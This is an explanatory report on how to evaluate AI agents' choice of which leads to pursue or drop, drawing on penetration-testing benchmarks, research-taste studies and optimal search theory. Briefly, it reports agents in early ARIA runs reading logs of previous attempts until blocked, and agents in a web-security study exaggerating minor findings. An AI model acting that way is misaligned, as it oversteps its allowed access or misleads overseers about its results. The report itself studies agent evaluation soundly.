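# Measuring how well AI agents choose which leads to pursue and which to drop

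## What triaging leads means, and why success rates hide it

Open-ended work turns up more leads, or possible lines of work, than anyone has time to follow. Triage means deciding which leads to pursue, in what order and with how much effort, and when to drop them. Emergency doctors triage patients, while security testers and scientists triage clues and ideas. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do open-ended work with little supervision, so their results depend on which leads they choose as well as how well they pursue them. Most tests of these systems record only the combined result.

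A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a company gives a tester one week, or forty working hours, on its network. Her scans turn up several hundred services (programs that answer requests over the network, such as websites and databases), and a dozen look suspicious because of an outdated version number, a login page with an odd error message, or a folder that ought to be private. Following one of these leads to a definite answer takes her eight hours, so she can follow five of the twelve. If two of the twelve are real weaknesses and she picks five at random, she finds 0.83 weaknesses on average, and in about a third of such weeks she finds none. If she can instead recognise a dead end after two hours, the ten dead ends take twenty hours and the two real weaknesses take sixteen, so she finds both within thirty-six hours, even though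 she is no better at breaking in.

Each of the dozen signs is a lead, a possible line of work whose value is unknown until someone works on it. Execution is carrying out a lead after choosing it. When the tester is an AI agent, a language model repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools and memory. Evaluators usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and report the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completed.

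### The same decisions in security testing and in research

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) describes the four phases of standard penetration testing methods. The tester gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), identifies running services and possible entry points (enumeration), breaks in (exploitation), and then raises her privileges on that machine and moves to others (post-exploitation). She searches broadly at first, across everything the target exposes, and then deeply along the paths that look promising. In practice she goes back and forth, because a password she finds on one machine may give her a dozen new leads on the next, and she has to weigh those against the ones she already had.

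A scientist chooses a problem, chooses an experiment that bears on it, and interprets the result, which usually suggests several further experiments. The judgment behind these choices is called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results, as distinct from implementation, which means writing code, debugging and running the experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also counts choosing what to read as part of research taste. *TasteVal* measures experimental taste, the narrower skill that remains when someone else has chosen the problem.

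The two fields differ in how quickly people can tell whether a lead is worth pursuing. A tester often learns within hours whether they can get past a login page. A research idea may take weeks of computation to test, and the answer tends to be a matter of degree, so poor choices waste more time and computing power in research. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 research update by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, argues that a model with strong taste gets more insight from less computing power because it picks the right experiment to run. AI companies seem to have left these choices to people so far. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, which looked at agents inside four leading AI labs and found no evidence that any of the labs relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

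### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each get one attempt at every task in a benchmark. Agent A chooses a worthwhile lead on 80% of tasks and solves 50% of those tasks. Agent B chooses a worthwhile lead on only 50% of tasks but solves 80% of those. Both have a pass rate of 40%.

An agent's pass rate is p = c × e, where c is the probability that it chooses a worthwhile lead and e is the probability that it executes that lead once chosen. Because this is one equation with two unknowns, a pass rate of 40% is compatible with any c from 0.4 to 1, and an evaluator who has only the pass rate can say very little about either skill.

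The difference matters when conditions change. If both agents had tools so good that execution never failed, A's success rate would rise to 80% and B's to 50%. If a human expert chose the leads instead, B would reach 80% and A 50%. On a larger network with many more dead ends, B's score would probably suffer more, but its developers could not have predicted this from the original 40%.

Real agents can try several leads in one run, and one that executes quickly can make up for poor choices by checking more leads before the budget runs out. This makes the pass rate even harder to interpret, because some of what looks like good judgment may be speed.

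Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper argues the thesis in its title, *Why AI R&D benchmarks need to measure research judgment separately*. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it for the distinction between taste and implementation, and they make the related complaint that benchmarks that run a research task from end to end mix the two skills. Kanke writes that an agent whose experiments have predictable outcomes, or that is confidently wrong about what they will show, spends a limited budget poorly "even if it runs every experiment correctly".

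Deng and colleagues offer some evidence from security on how much failure comes from choosing the wrong leads. They collected 200 records of failed attempts, 40 from each of five penetration-testing systems running on models from 2024 and 2025, and two researchers sorted the failures by hand. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or a piece of knowledge, or had the right approach but carried it out badly, for example by issuing a malformed command. In the other 58%, the agent had tools it had already used successfully in the same session but still went in the wrong direction.

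Only part of that 58% is bad triage. The errors of choice in a strict sense are committing to one path too early (16% of all failures) and exploring without ever moving on to attack (12%), which together make up 28% of failures. The rest are agents that forgot passwords they had found earlier (18%) and agents that completed single stages of an attack but could not combine them (12%).

The mix of failures also shifted with the length of the task. On a set of 104 web challenges that mostly take one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of the failures. On a simulated company network where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted whatever tools the agents had. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks will therefore tend to depend mostly on execution and little on planning and choice. The five systems scored between 40% and 49% on the web challenges when they ran on GPT-5,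 but those scores don't show the mix of failures or how it changes with task length.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests a related skill, knowing when to ask for help. It compares agents that have all the information a task requires with agents that lack some of it and must decide whether to ask. Pass rates fell from 75–89% in the first condition to 4–24% in the second. Asking for help is a different judgment from choosing a lead, so the size of the drop does not apply to triage. But the results show that agents with very weak judgment can still have high pass rates when a test doesn't require that judgment.

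### What a capture-the-flag test leaves out

Many security benchmarks are modelled on capture-the-flag competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness in a system, and a competitor who submits the flag has proved that the break-in worked. This is convenient for evaluators because a program can mark the answers, but the classic format also removes most of the triage.

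An agent given a single target doesn't have to decide where to look first. In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) therefore put forty vulnerable services into one environment. They note that isolated targets have no distractors and so produce fewer dead ends.

In a competition, the agent can also take for granted that a solution exists, so it should keep going even after three hours of failure. A real system may have no exploitable weakness at all, as Deng and colleagues point out. Three hours of failure are then evidence that the agent should move on. An agent that never gives up loses only its budget in a competition, but in the field it may spend the whole week on a target it can't exploit.

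The flag is also an unmistakable sign of success, whereas a real tester has to judge whether an odd response means anything. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents without such a sign tended to report false positives, exaggerated minor findings and struggled to tell meaningful access from noise.

The same study contains a rough before-and-after comparison. The two companies built ten challenges modelled on real weaknesses, and an experienced penetration tester solved them first to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then solved nine of the ten, six of them at an expected cost of under a dollar per success. Next, the companies pointed the agents at the whole domain that hosted the challenges and told them to look for weaknesses anywhere. The agents found fewer flags, and each one cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.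 They jumped between subdomains, tested surface-level issues and seldom dug into promising leads, whereas the human tester narrowed the search as interesting signals appeared. The flags were still there and there was still certain to be something to find, so the extra cost came only from giving the agents a choice of targets. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figures are best read as a record of 2025.

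Agents still have to do some triage when there is only one target. In one of the ten challenges, the weakness was a public folder named "uploads". The agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try, and in the runs where the list lacked that word, they turned to sophisticated attacks and never found the folder. A pass rate on classic challenges therefore reflects mostly execution and a little triage skill, though nobody has measured how much.

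### The four parts of triage

Triage involves several distinct judgments, and an agent may be good at one and poor at another.

Triaging leads begins with estimating what a lead is worth before putting much effort into it. This means judging how likely the lead is to succeed, how valuable success would be, and how much work it would take to find out. Deng and colleagues found that agents were especially poor at estimating the work, and committed to unproductive paths because they could not tell whether a path required three steps or thirty. Kanke points out that in research, a small trial experiment is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance, so an idea that is almost certain to work may be a poor lead.

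Choosing among leads is different from judging each one, because leads compete for a limited budget. An agent might judge every lead correctly and still divide its time badly, for example by giving each of twelve leads three hours when two of them deserved fifteen. Its regret, a quantity studied formally in decision theory, is the value it loses compared with the best choices possible on the same information. Such choices recur throughout a long task. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) distinguishes its own test, which measures whether an agent picks the better direction at a fork within a long task, from ordinary benchmarks, which measure whether the agent completes the task.

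Once an agent starts work on a lead, it has to interpret the evidence it finds. A strange error message may be the first sign of a vulnerability or a harmless quirk. A new training method that beats the old one by half a percent may be an improvement or a lucky run. Misreading the evidence leads to bad decisions later, because an agent that mistakes noise for progress will keep working on a lead for what look like good reasons.

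The last part is dropping a lead. An agent can err by spending effort on a lead that was not worth pursuing (wasted pursuit) or by giving up one that was (wrong drop). The trade publication R&D World reported on a trial in which agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up papers without human involvement. The agents had trouble deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing time and recognising when an approach was no longer viable.

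Wiz Research and Irregular give an example from a real security incident. An alarm had gone off at a Wiz customer, and the server behind it showed visitors only a blank error page. The investigators gave an agent three folders that a first scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all of them elaborate attacks on those folders, and got nowhere. A human investigator then dropped the folders, ran a wider scan with 350,000 possible names, found an exposed administration page and logged in with the default password, all in about five minutes. This is a single case, and the comparison is not quite fair, since the human had watched the agent fail and the agent had started from a misleadingly narrow list.

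Wasted pursuit of this kind is easier to spot afterwards than a wrong drop, because the log contains an hour of fruitless calls. If the agent had instead looked at the right page for a minute and moved on, the log would show a sensible-looking decision, and nobody would learn what the page held unless they went back to it. An evaluator who wants to count wrong drops has to know what the abandoned leads contained, either by planting it there or by paying someone to follow them.

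## What an ideal chooser would do

Counting wrong drops also requires comparing the agent with an ideal chooser, who knows exactly what the agent knew about each lead and always makes the choice with the best average result. Mathematicians and economists worked out how such a chooser behaves in several simplified settings, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. The rules they found are short enough to apply by hand.

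### When one success is enough

Suppose a tester needs one way into a network, and any will do. Each of her leads has a probability p of working and takes c hours to try, and a failure on one lead doesn't change the probability that the others will work. On average, she gets in soonest if she tries the leads in descending order of p/c, the probability of success per hour.

Say one lead takes ten hours and works half the time, while another takes one hour and works 20% of the time. A chooser who starts with the short lead spends one hour on it and, in the 80% of cases where it fails, another ten on the long one, for an average of 9 hours. Starting with the long lead takes ten hours and, half the time, one more, for an average of 10.5. The short lead is less likely to work, but its chance of success per hour spent is 20%, compared with 5% for the long one.

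The same comparison determines the order of any two neighbours in a longer list. The expected cost is cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ if lead i is tried before lead j, and cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ in the reverse order, so i should go first whenever pᵢ/cᵢ is larger than pⱼ/cⱼ. Because each ratio depends only on its own lead, a tester who finds a new lead halfway through can insert it into her order without recalculating the rest, as Barnett noted in a 1983 conference paper.

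Some leads become available only after others have been tried. Kadane and Simon proved in *Optimal Detection Search* (1975) that the tester should then rank whole sequences of leads by their combined chance of success relative to the expected time they take. Suppose a guest account takes an hour to try and has a 5% chance of giving her what she needs. Only after trying it can she try the admin tool behind it, which takes another hour and has an 80% chance. An unrelated lead takes an hour and has a 30% chance. The guest account is the least likely of the three to work, but she needs 2.1 hours on average if she starts there and 2.4 if she starts with the unrelated lead.

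Research projects often have the opposite structure, because every part has to succeed. The essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time, which is usually the part most likely to make the project fail soon. In one of its examples, a 30-minute task succeeds 90% of the time and a four-hour task succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the short task first saves 24 minutes on average, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and the four-hour task can be skipped. Doing the long task first saves 18 minutes. If the long task took only two hours, it should go first. The four-hour task should also go first, by a narrow margin, if failures can appear at any point during a task and not just at the end.

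### When the prizes differ

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved the problem for leads with different payoffs. In the model, Pandora has several closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize X. She knows the odds of each possible prize size beforehand, but not the actual size. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize.

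Weitzman gave each box an index z, which he called its reservation price. It is the number that solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting zero when it falls short. If Pandora already held a prize worth exactly z, the average gain from opening the box would equal the cost, and she wouldn't care whether she opened it or stopped. Her best policy is to open the boxes in descending order of z and stop as soon as her best prize exceeds the z of every box still closed.

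For a box that contains a prize worth v with probability p and is otherwise empty, the equation becomes p(v − z) = c, so z = v − c/p. If all the prizes are the same size, ranking boxes by z gives the same order as ranking them by p/c.

| Box | Prize | Chance | Cost to open | Average net value | Index z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50% | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| C | 10 | 90% | 1 | 8 | 8.9 |

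Pandora should open A first, although B alone earns more than three times as much on average as A alone. If A is empty, she opens B, and if B is empty too, she opens C. Opening only B and then, if needed, C earns an average of −4 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 8 = 20. Starting with A earns an average of −5 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 23.

A comes first because B and C will still be there if A is empty, and a prize of 100 would end the search at once and save the cost of opening them. For the same reason, a box's index depends only on the possible prizes above z and their odds, not on how far the other outcomes fall below z. Weitzman concluded that long shots with high payoffs should be prime candidates for early investigation, even when Pandora is unlikely to end up keeping a prize from one of them.

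His example involves two research projects that could each yield a cheaper way of making the same product. The safe project costs less, finishes sooner and is worth 55.5 on average by itself. The risky one is worth only 19.7 by itself but has a 20% chance of saving 240. The best plan starts with the risky project and earns 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with the safe one.

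The order matters little there, and in the table too Pandora would lose only 0.4 by opening B first and choosing perfectly from then on. But mistakes about order can lose much more. Scully and Terenin (2025) point out in *The Gittins Index* that a chooser who looks only one step ahead can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount. Using the wrong rule can also lose a lot. Someone who ranked the three boxes by probability divided by cost, and stopped at the first success, would start with C and earn less than 10 on average.

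### Leads that reveal their worth gradually

Pandora learns everything about a box when she opens it, but an hour's work on most real leads shows only whether another hour looks worthwhile. The Gittins index also covers this case. Scully and Terenin explain it as a comparison between an uncertain option and a guaranteed one. A lead's index is the value of the guaranteed prize that would leave the chooser indifferent between taking it now and working on the lead for at least one more step, with the right to switch to the prize later.

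If the leads are independent and each one stays the same while the chooser works on the others, the best policy is always to work on the lead with the highest current index. Under this policy, the chooser drops a lead as soon as its index falls below that of another lead or below the prize in hand.

Suppose that Pandora sees a label after spending 1 of the 5 that box A costs. Four times out of five the label shows that the box is empty, and otherwise the chance of finding the 100 rises to 50%. The prize, the overall 10% chance and the full cost are unchanged, but A's index rises from 50 to 82 because she can now quit after spending 1. A good label raises the index further, to 92, while a bad one lowers it below zero and she moves on to B. Her average result improves from 23 to 26.2.

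That improvement of 3.2 is the value of the information on the label, meaning the average gain from the better decisions it makes possible. *The Value of Information in War* credits the idea to the Stanford professor Ronald Howard and dates it to 1966. Information that could not change any decision is worth nothing. In the original version of the game, without labels, a free and reliable tip about whether A is empty would be worth 4.5 to Pandora, because it would save her the cost of 5 in nine games out of ten. The same tip about C would be worth less than 0.05, because she reaches C in only 45% of games, C is empty in a tenth of those, and skipping it saves only 1.

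### Regret and the two errors

Evaluators can measure the loss from bad triage as regret, which is the ideal chooser's average result minus that of the policy under test when both have the same information. If Pandora never opens A, she earns 20 while the ideal chooser averages 23, so her regret is 3.

The index defines both triage errors. A wasted pursuit is effort spent on a lead when another lead, or the prize in hand, has a higher index. If Pandora has won 40 from box B and opens C anyway, she loses 1, because nothing in C could improve on what she has. A wrong drop is giving up a lead for good while its index is still higher than that of whatever she pursues or settles for instead. Skipping A is a wrong drop, and it loses her more on average than opening C does, although an observer would see nothing wrong in nine games out of ten.

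By this definition, opening A and finding it empty is not a wasted pursuit. An evaluator who counted all the hours an agent spent on dead ends as waste would penalise the best available choice 90% of the time.

Regret compares an agent with an ideal chooser that has the same information, not with one that has hindsight. Someone who could see inside the boxes would earn 29.3 on average, 6.3 more than the ideal chooser. Some measures also count that gap against the agent, such as simple regret, which Scully and Terenin define as the average gap between the best value that existed and the best one the search found. Simple regret can be useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, but a high figure may mean only that the tasks' outcomes were hard to predict.

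### Why a good choice can end badly

Suppose Pandora plays the three-box game against a rival who never opens A, and both face the same boxes. In 90% of rounds A is empty and the rival finishes exactly 5 ahead. In the other 10% Pandora finishes 75 ahead on average, which gives her an average advantage of 3 over all rounds. Over ten rounds there is a 35% chance that A is empty every time and the rival wins all ten, despite being the worse chooser. It would take about 270 rounds for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

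A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of skill at choosing. An evaluator who knows the odds learns more about Pandora's skill from her choice to open A than from what was in it.

People find it difficult to judge decisions this way. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students read about medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome should have made no difference, but they still rated the thinking as better when things had gone well. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again. Expert reviewers who grade an agent's choices after reading how the run ended could easily make the same mistake. Hiding the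 ending from them would be a simple precaution.

### How well the rules fit real work

Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic and listed what he had left out, including correlated prizes, backing out of a project halfway, working on several projects at once, new opportunities and deadlines. He still believed that "something like Pandora's Rule should remain part of any optimal sequential search policy", though he admitted this might be wishful thinking.

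Deadlines are probably the most common complication. The tester with a ten-hour lead and a one-hour lead should start with the short one if she has unlimited time. If she has exactly ten hours, starting with the short lead leaves too little time for the long one, and her chance of getting in falls from 50% to 20%. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, studied this different goal of maximising the probability of success when every search has a cost. A limit also changes Pandora's choice. If she may open only two boxes, she earns 20.5 by starting with B and 19.4 by starting with A. An agent near the end of its budget should therefore choose safer leads than it would have at the start, and an evaluator who ignores the deadline will mistake this for timidity.

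The tester's problem also differs from Pandora's because Pandora keeps only one prize, whereas a tester on a week's contract reports every weakness she finds. When prizes add up, a big early find is no reason to stop, so long shots lose part of their advantage. Without a deadline, she should follow every lead that is worth more than the effort it takes, but with only a week, she has to choose the set of leads that makes the best use of her time.

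The theory can handle some cases where leads produce further leads. In a branching bandit, working on one option can replace it with several new ones. Scully and Terenin report that an index policy is still optimal in several versions of this problem, provided the chooser knows how likely each kind of new option is. The value of a password found on one machine is then the value of what it opens directly plus the average value of whatever that leads to. In practice, a tester has only a rough idea of that average.

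Correlation between leads is a bigger problem. If one server lacks a security patch, other servers with the same administrator probably lack it too, so one result changes the odds on a dozen leads. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, the chooser should favour leads whose results are informative about other leads, but he saw no simple rule for doing so in general. A practical substitute is to recompute every index after each result, as though the leads were independent from then on. Scully and Terenin describe tests of this approach in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding a system's best settings in few trials. It matched or beat most alternatives, though it is not optimal.

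In research, the hard part is often working out how far a failure generalises. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* warns that one failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to implement an idea, so its failure is little reason to drop the idea. It also describes the opposite mistake of spending months on a series of approaches that all failed for the same reason, when the evidence needed to see this was available within a couple of weeks.

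There may also be several ways to work on the same lead. A tester can probe a login page with a quick automated scan or attack it by hand, and the better choice can depend on what else she has to do. Once a chooser can take a box without looking inside, the index policy is no longer optimal, and Scully and Terenin report that finding the best policy becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases efficiently. For penetration testing, *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) cites experiments in which researchers could compute optimal attack policies only for networks of up to 25 machines, even with a very restricted set of actions. Evaluators can therefore compute exact regret mainly in small tasks that they build themselves, with odds they have set.

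All of these rules assume the odds are known. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that a version of Weitzman's index remains optimal for many ways of learning the odds during the search. But a chooser still needs an initial estimate, and at least one penetration-testing agent uses a heuristic difficulty score instead of a probability.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tried to separate estimating the odds from acting on them. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, a version of Pandora's game with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could guess or check boxes, but checking reduced the reward. It followed the optimal policy in 94% of 100 games when it was told the probabilities, and in 23% when it wasn't. Even a small model, then, can apply the rule when it is given the odds. The lower score is weak evidence about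 the model's ability to estimate the odds, because it had no clues to estimate them from.

Their question-answering test is more informative on that point. The model had to choose between answering from memory and looking up the answer first for a smaller reward. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, and a statistical correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to about 3 points. Yet giving the model the corrected estimates raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

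The best lead may also be missing from the chooser's list. In the security incident that Wiz Research and Irregular described, the agent had three folders to attack, and the page that mattered was in none of them, so ranking the three perfectly would not have helped. A chooser can handle this by treating the search for new leads as another lead, one that takes effort and may find nothing, and turning to it when the known leads start to look poor. The human investigator in that incident did roughly this. An evaluator who measures regret only against the leads on the agent's list will miss the agent's failure to search for better ones.

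Finally, a lead's odds of success depend on who pursues it. In the model of software attacks in *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025), an expert is more likely to succeed than a novice on the same attack path. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* splits the probability of finding a hidden object in a given box into two factors: the chance that the object is there, and the chance that a search finds it if it is. The ideal chooser ranks boxes by the product of the two, divided by the cost of the search. The second factor depends on execution, so the right choice of leads depends partly on how well the agent can pursue them and at what cost.

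Suppose box A represents a subtle weakness that an expert can exploit whenever it exists, but that a weaker agent can exploit only half the time. For the weaker agent, the chance of the prize falls from 10% to 5%, and A's index falls from 50 to 0. The weaker agent loses nothing by skipping A, while the expert would lose 3 by wrongly dropping it. An evaluator who graded both against the expert's list of good leads would penalize the weaker agent for a sensible decision.

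## Experiments that separate choosing from executing

Two benchmarks from 2024 show how end-to-end tests mix choosing with executing. In METR's RE-Bench, agents work for hours on research-engineering problems, such as making a slow training script run faster. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, agents enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Both benchmarks score the final result, so a better idea and cleaner code can raise the score by the same amount.

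*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that write a plan and then follow it. Replacing a general-purpose executor with executors built for each type of plan raised success in a text game of household tasks from 48% to 92%, so many of the failures had come from execution.

Comparing logged runs with good choices to those with bad ones doesn't separate choosing from executing either. Agents tend to choose well on easy tasks, so the comparison is partly between easy tasks and hard ones. Zhang (2026) gives this warning in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* about comparing runs in which an agent looked up instructions with runs in which it didn't. To separate the two skills, evaluators have to change one and hold the other constant, and there are five main ways to do this.

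| Design | What stays the same | What evaluators measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial execution | The ease of following any lead | How soon the agent finds the answer | Judging how much work a lead needs |
| Alone and among distractors | Task and agent | The drop in score when distractors appear | Distraction unrelated to choice |
| Swapped roles | Tasks | The score of each chooser with each executor | Agents' knowledge of their own abilities |
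| Best known choice | Task and executor | The score lost through the agent's own choice | Leads that nobody listed |
| Replay | Everything before one decision | The average result of each option | Choices that pay off only in combination |

### Making execution trivial

If following each lead takes one easy step, differences in score must come from something other than execution. In BBQ-Bench, short for black-box query benchmark, Wu, Zhang and Zhang gave models 20 hidden functions to identify, ten on numbers and ten on strings of letters. One function tests whether a number is prime, and another returns the length of a string's longest palindromic subsequence. In each round the model submits some inputs, sees the outputs and updates a page of notes. It then predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs, and solves the task if it gets them all right within 20 or 30 rounds.

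Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 92.5%. It identified 3a − 10b + 5c in three queries, the minimum needed to determine three unknown coefficients, and it found a numerical threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Weaker runs usually failed because the model settled on a false hypothesis too early. GPT-4.1, for example, kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. It concluded that the function depended on each letter's position, when it depended on alphabetical rank, and did not notice the contradiction when it finally tried an unsorted string.

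Several models beat a group of 12 first-year students at MIT, but the comparison favours the models because they saw the test inputs and could take hints from them, while the students explained their answers in words. GPT-5.1 apparently worked out one rule by noticing how many of the test inputs contained "ab". Wu and colleagues ran only two to eight trials per model, and the best score is already so high that the test can show little improvement in the much stronger models released since.

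The benchmark also combines choosing a query with interpreting the answer. On one string task, GPT-4.1 guessed the rule in 13 of 200 attempts when it saw only the sample pairs. In ten longer runs where it collected its own data and kept no notes, it was right in 1 of 219 attempts, and that success came before its first query. The extra data made GPT-4.1 worse, but the result doesn't show whether it chose uninformative inputs or misread informative ones. Giving the same data to a second model would help distinguish these explanations.

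The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a harder test around a scaffold called Albert, in which one language model plays several roles. A Theorist proposes hypotheses, a Director picks which one to test next and decides when to stop, and a Technician runs the experiment and is told not to invent its own plan. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, put Albert into five simulated worlds for up to 24 hours each. Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules, which differ from those on Earth so that remembered facts are little help.

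GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world of causal relationships, Gemini found all of them and GPT-5.5 found all but one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and subtracted nothing for false rules. Separate roles make it easier to trace a failure to a bad hypothesis or a poor choice of experiment, but the score covers all the roles together. In early runs, some agents also read the logs of previous attempts, until ARIA blocked access to them.

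In ARIA's other test, Albert mixes 40 ingredients to make the best material it can. Its measurements are noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. When the models could write their own analysis code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Without the penalty, the test would have rewarded Gemini's results without accounting for the extra experiments.

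Even when experiments carry a charge, the charge is the same for each one and the result comes back immediately, so the agent never has to judge how much work a lead will take.

### The same task alone and among distractors

Evaluators can keep execution realistic by giving an agent the same task twice, once with only the right lead available and once with other leads available too. Wiz Research and Irregular did this informally when they moved their agents from single targets to a whole domain.

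A more systematic version comes from research on agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job. The agent chooses from a list of short descriptions and opens a skill's full instructions only if it thinks they apply. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ACES that tests a skill in two modes. In isolation mode the skill is the only one available, and in group mode it sits among other skills, including decoys. In both modes the agent does the same tasks with and without the skill, and the difference in score is the skill's lift. The routing premium is the lift in group mode minus the lift in isolation mode.

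Suppose a skill raises an agent's score from 50 to 75 in isolation and from 50 to 65 in a group. The lifts are 25 and 15, so the routing premium is −10, and the agent lost 10 points by having to pick out the skill. Now suppose the decoys also distract the agent when the skill is absent, so the skill raises its group score from 40 to 65. The lift is then 25 in both modes and the premium is zero, although with the skill, the agent still scored 10 points lower in the group than in isolation. The premium is therefore better suited to judging skills than agents. Comparing 75 with 65 directly is a better way to judge the agent.

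The ACES paper defines the premium but gives no measured value for it. Its closest result is a stress test with five skills and two scaffolds. Agents passed 72.5% of tasks when they could see one skill and 55% when they could see 50, and the average time per task rose from 258 to 1,290 seconds.

Some of that loss may come from the extra text in 50 descriptions rather than from poor choices. A study by Song and Wei, which Zhang reviews, tried to separate the two effects. Expanding a set of helpful skills to a library of 202 lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. Song and Wei attributed 14 points to picking the wrong skills (95% interval 6 to 26) and 7 to the longer text (−13 to 25). They had kept only cases in which every original skill had already improved the pass rate. If they measured the drop from those same runs, part of it is due to chance, because selecting cases that improved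 favors lucky runs.

### Swapping choosers and executors

Suppose agent X solves 30% of a set of tasks and agent Y solves 60%. To find out how much of the gap comes from better choices, an evaluator can let each agent choose which leads the other pursues.

| | X executes | Y executes |
|---|---|---|
| **X chooses** | 30% | 50% |
| **Y chooses** | 45% | 60% |

If the evaluator replaces the chooser first, the score rises from 30% to 45%, so Y's choices seem to add 15 points. If the evaluator replaces the executor first, the score rises to 50%, and Y's choices then add only 10 more. Averaged over both orders, choice accounts for 12.5 points of the 30-point gain and execution for 17.5.

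This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It works for any number of components, but each added component doubles the number of combinations to run. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five optional parts of an agent. On a question-answering test with a small model, tools raised the score by 0.177 on average, while a planning step lowered it by 0.029. Switching a planning step on and off shows only whether the step helps one model, so an evaluator who wants to know which of two models plans better has to swap planners.

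The four cells also test the formula p = c × e. If it held, Y working alone would score 0.50 × 0.45 / 0.30, or 75%. Y scores 60%, so the two skills overlap, possibly because a fast executor can recover from a poor choice by trying something else.

TasteVal fills in one column of such a table, since Jaffe and Sherburn have different researchers direct the same programmer. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, filled in a whole table with three models. The planner saw a task and the first screen of a website and wrote a plan, and the executor had up to 30 actions to carry it out. The experiment used 158 tasks that agents without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts. The table below gives the percentage of tasks that each planner-executor pair solved at least once in five runs, when the planner wrote an ordinary list of steps.

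| Planner | GPT-4.1-mini executes | Qwen 2.5-VL executes | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

Gemini's plans produced the best results when GPT-4.1-mini executed them and the worst when Gemini did. Compared with GPT-4.1-mini's plans, they raised the score by 1.9 points in the first case and lowered it by 5.0 in the second. The average, a loss of about 1.6 points, hides this difference, so evaluators should publish the score for each planner-executor pair along with the average. The models are old, and the differences are small enough (5 points is eight tasks) that some of the pattern may be chance. The planners also wrote their plans before execution began, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would drop a lead when the evidence turns against it.

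### The right lead depends on who will pursue it

Swapping roles has a deeper problem, because the best lead depends on which agent will pursue it. Suppose a network offers two leads, a website and a compiled program, with time to attack only one. Agent X would succeed 60% of the time on the website and 20% on the program, while agent Y would succeed 30% of the time on the website and 70% on the program. Both agents know their strengths, so X picks the website and Y picks the program, and each has made the best possible choice.

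After a swap, Y attacks the website that X chose and succeeds 30% of the time, while X attacks the program that Y chose and succeeds 20% of the time. An evaluator who saw only those results would conclude that both agents choose badly. Averaging over both orders doesn't help, because it gives choice a contribution of zero and credits Y's whole 10-point advantage to execution. When another agent executes the choice, the test no longer measures how well the chooser knows its own abilities, which is part of good triage for an agent that works alone.

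Evaluators can tell the chooser what the executor is good at, for example by showing it a record of past attempts. The test then measures how well the chooser uses that information. This is the right skill to measure if the model will direct other models, but it doesn't show how well the model knows its own abilities.

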